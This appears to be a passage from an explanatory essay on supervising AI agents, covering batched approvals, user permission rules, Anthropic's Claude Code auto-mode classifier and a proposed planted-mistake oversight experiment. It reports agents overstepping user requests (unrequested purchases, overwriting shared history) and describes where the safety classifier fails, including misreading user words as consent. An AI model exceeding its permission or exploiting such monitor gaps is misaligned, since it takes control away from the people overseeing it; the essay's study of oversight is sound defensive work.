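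**Batching.** Suppose the agent sorts the 40,000 files into 200 batches of 200, and each file has a 99% chance of being unneeded. About 87% of the batches will contain at least one file that somebody needs. But if the manager can only accept or refuse a whole batch, even a manager who makes no mistakes should almost always accept. Accepting a batch with two needed files is still worth $198 \times 10 - 2 \times 100 = 1{,}780$, and refusing is better only when a batch contains at least 19 needed files. Asking therefore almost never changes the outcome unless the manager can strike out individual files, and then the manager has to find them in a list of 200.

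Batching works better when the same answer should apply to every file, such as everything one program wrote in a failed run. It can also reveal problems that are hard to see when the person is asked about each file separately, such as a plan to delete both copies of the same file. However, the person is more likely to miss a file that doesn't belong with the rest.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules with 113 people without software backgrounds. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

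The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Total time didn't fall reliably once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked and only 15 ran automatically, so careless "allow" rules were not the main cause of the weaker blocking.

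People in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't test this. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

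Claude Code users who approve commands in advance often do so very broadly. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. The rule allows any command for 5% of users and is about as permissive in practice for another 43%. Users who write a rule give up the chance to judge each case by its circumstances, and those who write one this broad give up nearly all control.

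An AI classifier can check every action without tiring. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through it. The classifier makes a fast first pass that leans towards blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

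In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

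This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands, to keep the agent from persuading it to approve an action. On the shared drive, the agent might have read the settings file that mentions the second calibration copy, but the classifier wouldn't have that information. It would also lack information about what the group had promised its funder unless the manager had mentioned it. Using an AI reviewer therefore means losing this kind of knowledge, and it isn't full deference because a trained model is standing in for the person.

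In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

**Asking only about irreversible steps.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how much damage each action could do and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether a step is recoverable, so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky.

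A holding folder looks like the best compromise for the shared drive. The agent can move files there without asking, and the manager needs to decide only before the agent empties it. A trial period still won't reveal the funder's files, though, and some damage from a reversible step is permanent. If an analysis runs without its calibration file, the group can restore the file the next day, but the wrong results may already be in a paper.

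Some users make a similar distinction on their own. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live systems. Users at two other companies keep control over what agents send to other people, because nobody can reliably take back a message.

### A test with planted mistakes

People can relax approval requirements for reliable agents only if they can tell which agents are reliable. Approval rates are a poor guide. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. The 97% approval rate could come from careful people with a good agent or from people who have stopped reading what they approve.

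Experimenters would get a better measurement by planting known mistakes in real work. Overseers would supervise agents working on the overseers' own data, which would be backed up, and perhaps one proposal in a hundred would be bad. The experimenters would vary the size of the decision, from a single command to a group of related files to a whole plan. For each size, they would record the share $s$ of bad proposals that people stop, the share $f$ of good ones that people refuse, the time each answer takes, and how all three change over the day.

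If a share $b$ of proposals is bad, a bad one loses $L$, a good one gains $G$, and an answer costs $c$ in attention, then asking about proposals that the agent would otherwise carry out is worthwhile when

$$b\,s\,L - (1-b)\,f\,G > c.$$

The questions also have to fit into the time available. Suppose the data manager can spare an hour a day for 20 working days. At 33 seconds an answer, the manager can make about 2,200 decisions, which is too few for the AI to defer on every file separately, so each decision has to cover 18 files on average. If the manager's judgement gets much worse after 50 answers a day, only 1,000 decisions will be good ones, and each will have to cover 40 files.

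People could have enough time to answer well if the AI asked them to approve plans. If the cleanup needs ten approvals, the manager can spend half an hour on each and finish in five hours. But we lack a good estimate of $s$, the share of bad plans that overseers stop. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users accepted. If overseers stopped all 29 bad plans planted in a test, we could be 95% confident that they stop more than 90% of plans like those. If one plan in a hundred were bad, the test would need about 2,900 plans, spread over many people.

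The experimenters should also run an AI reviewer on the same plans and count the mistakes that only people stop. In Anthropic's study, that number was six out of 1,053. It might be much higher for mistakes that depend on something the overseer knows and the AI doesn't, such as the funder's ten-year rule, so the planted mistakes should include some of these. If overseers miss most of those, asking about every plan would take hours of their time and add little protection.
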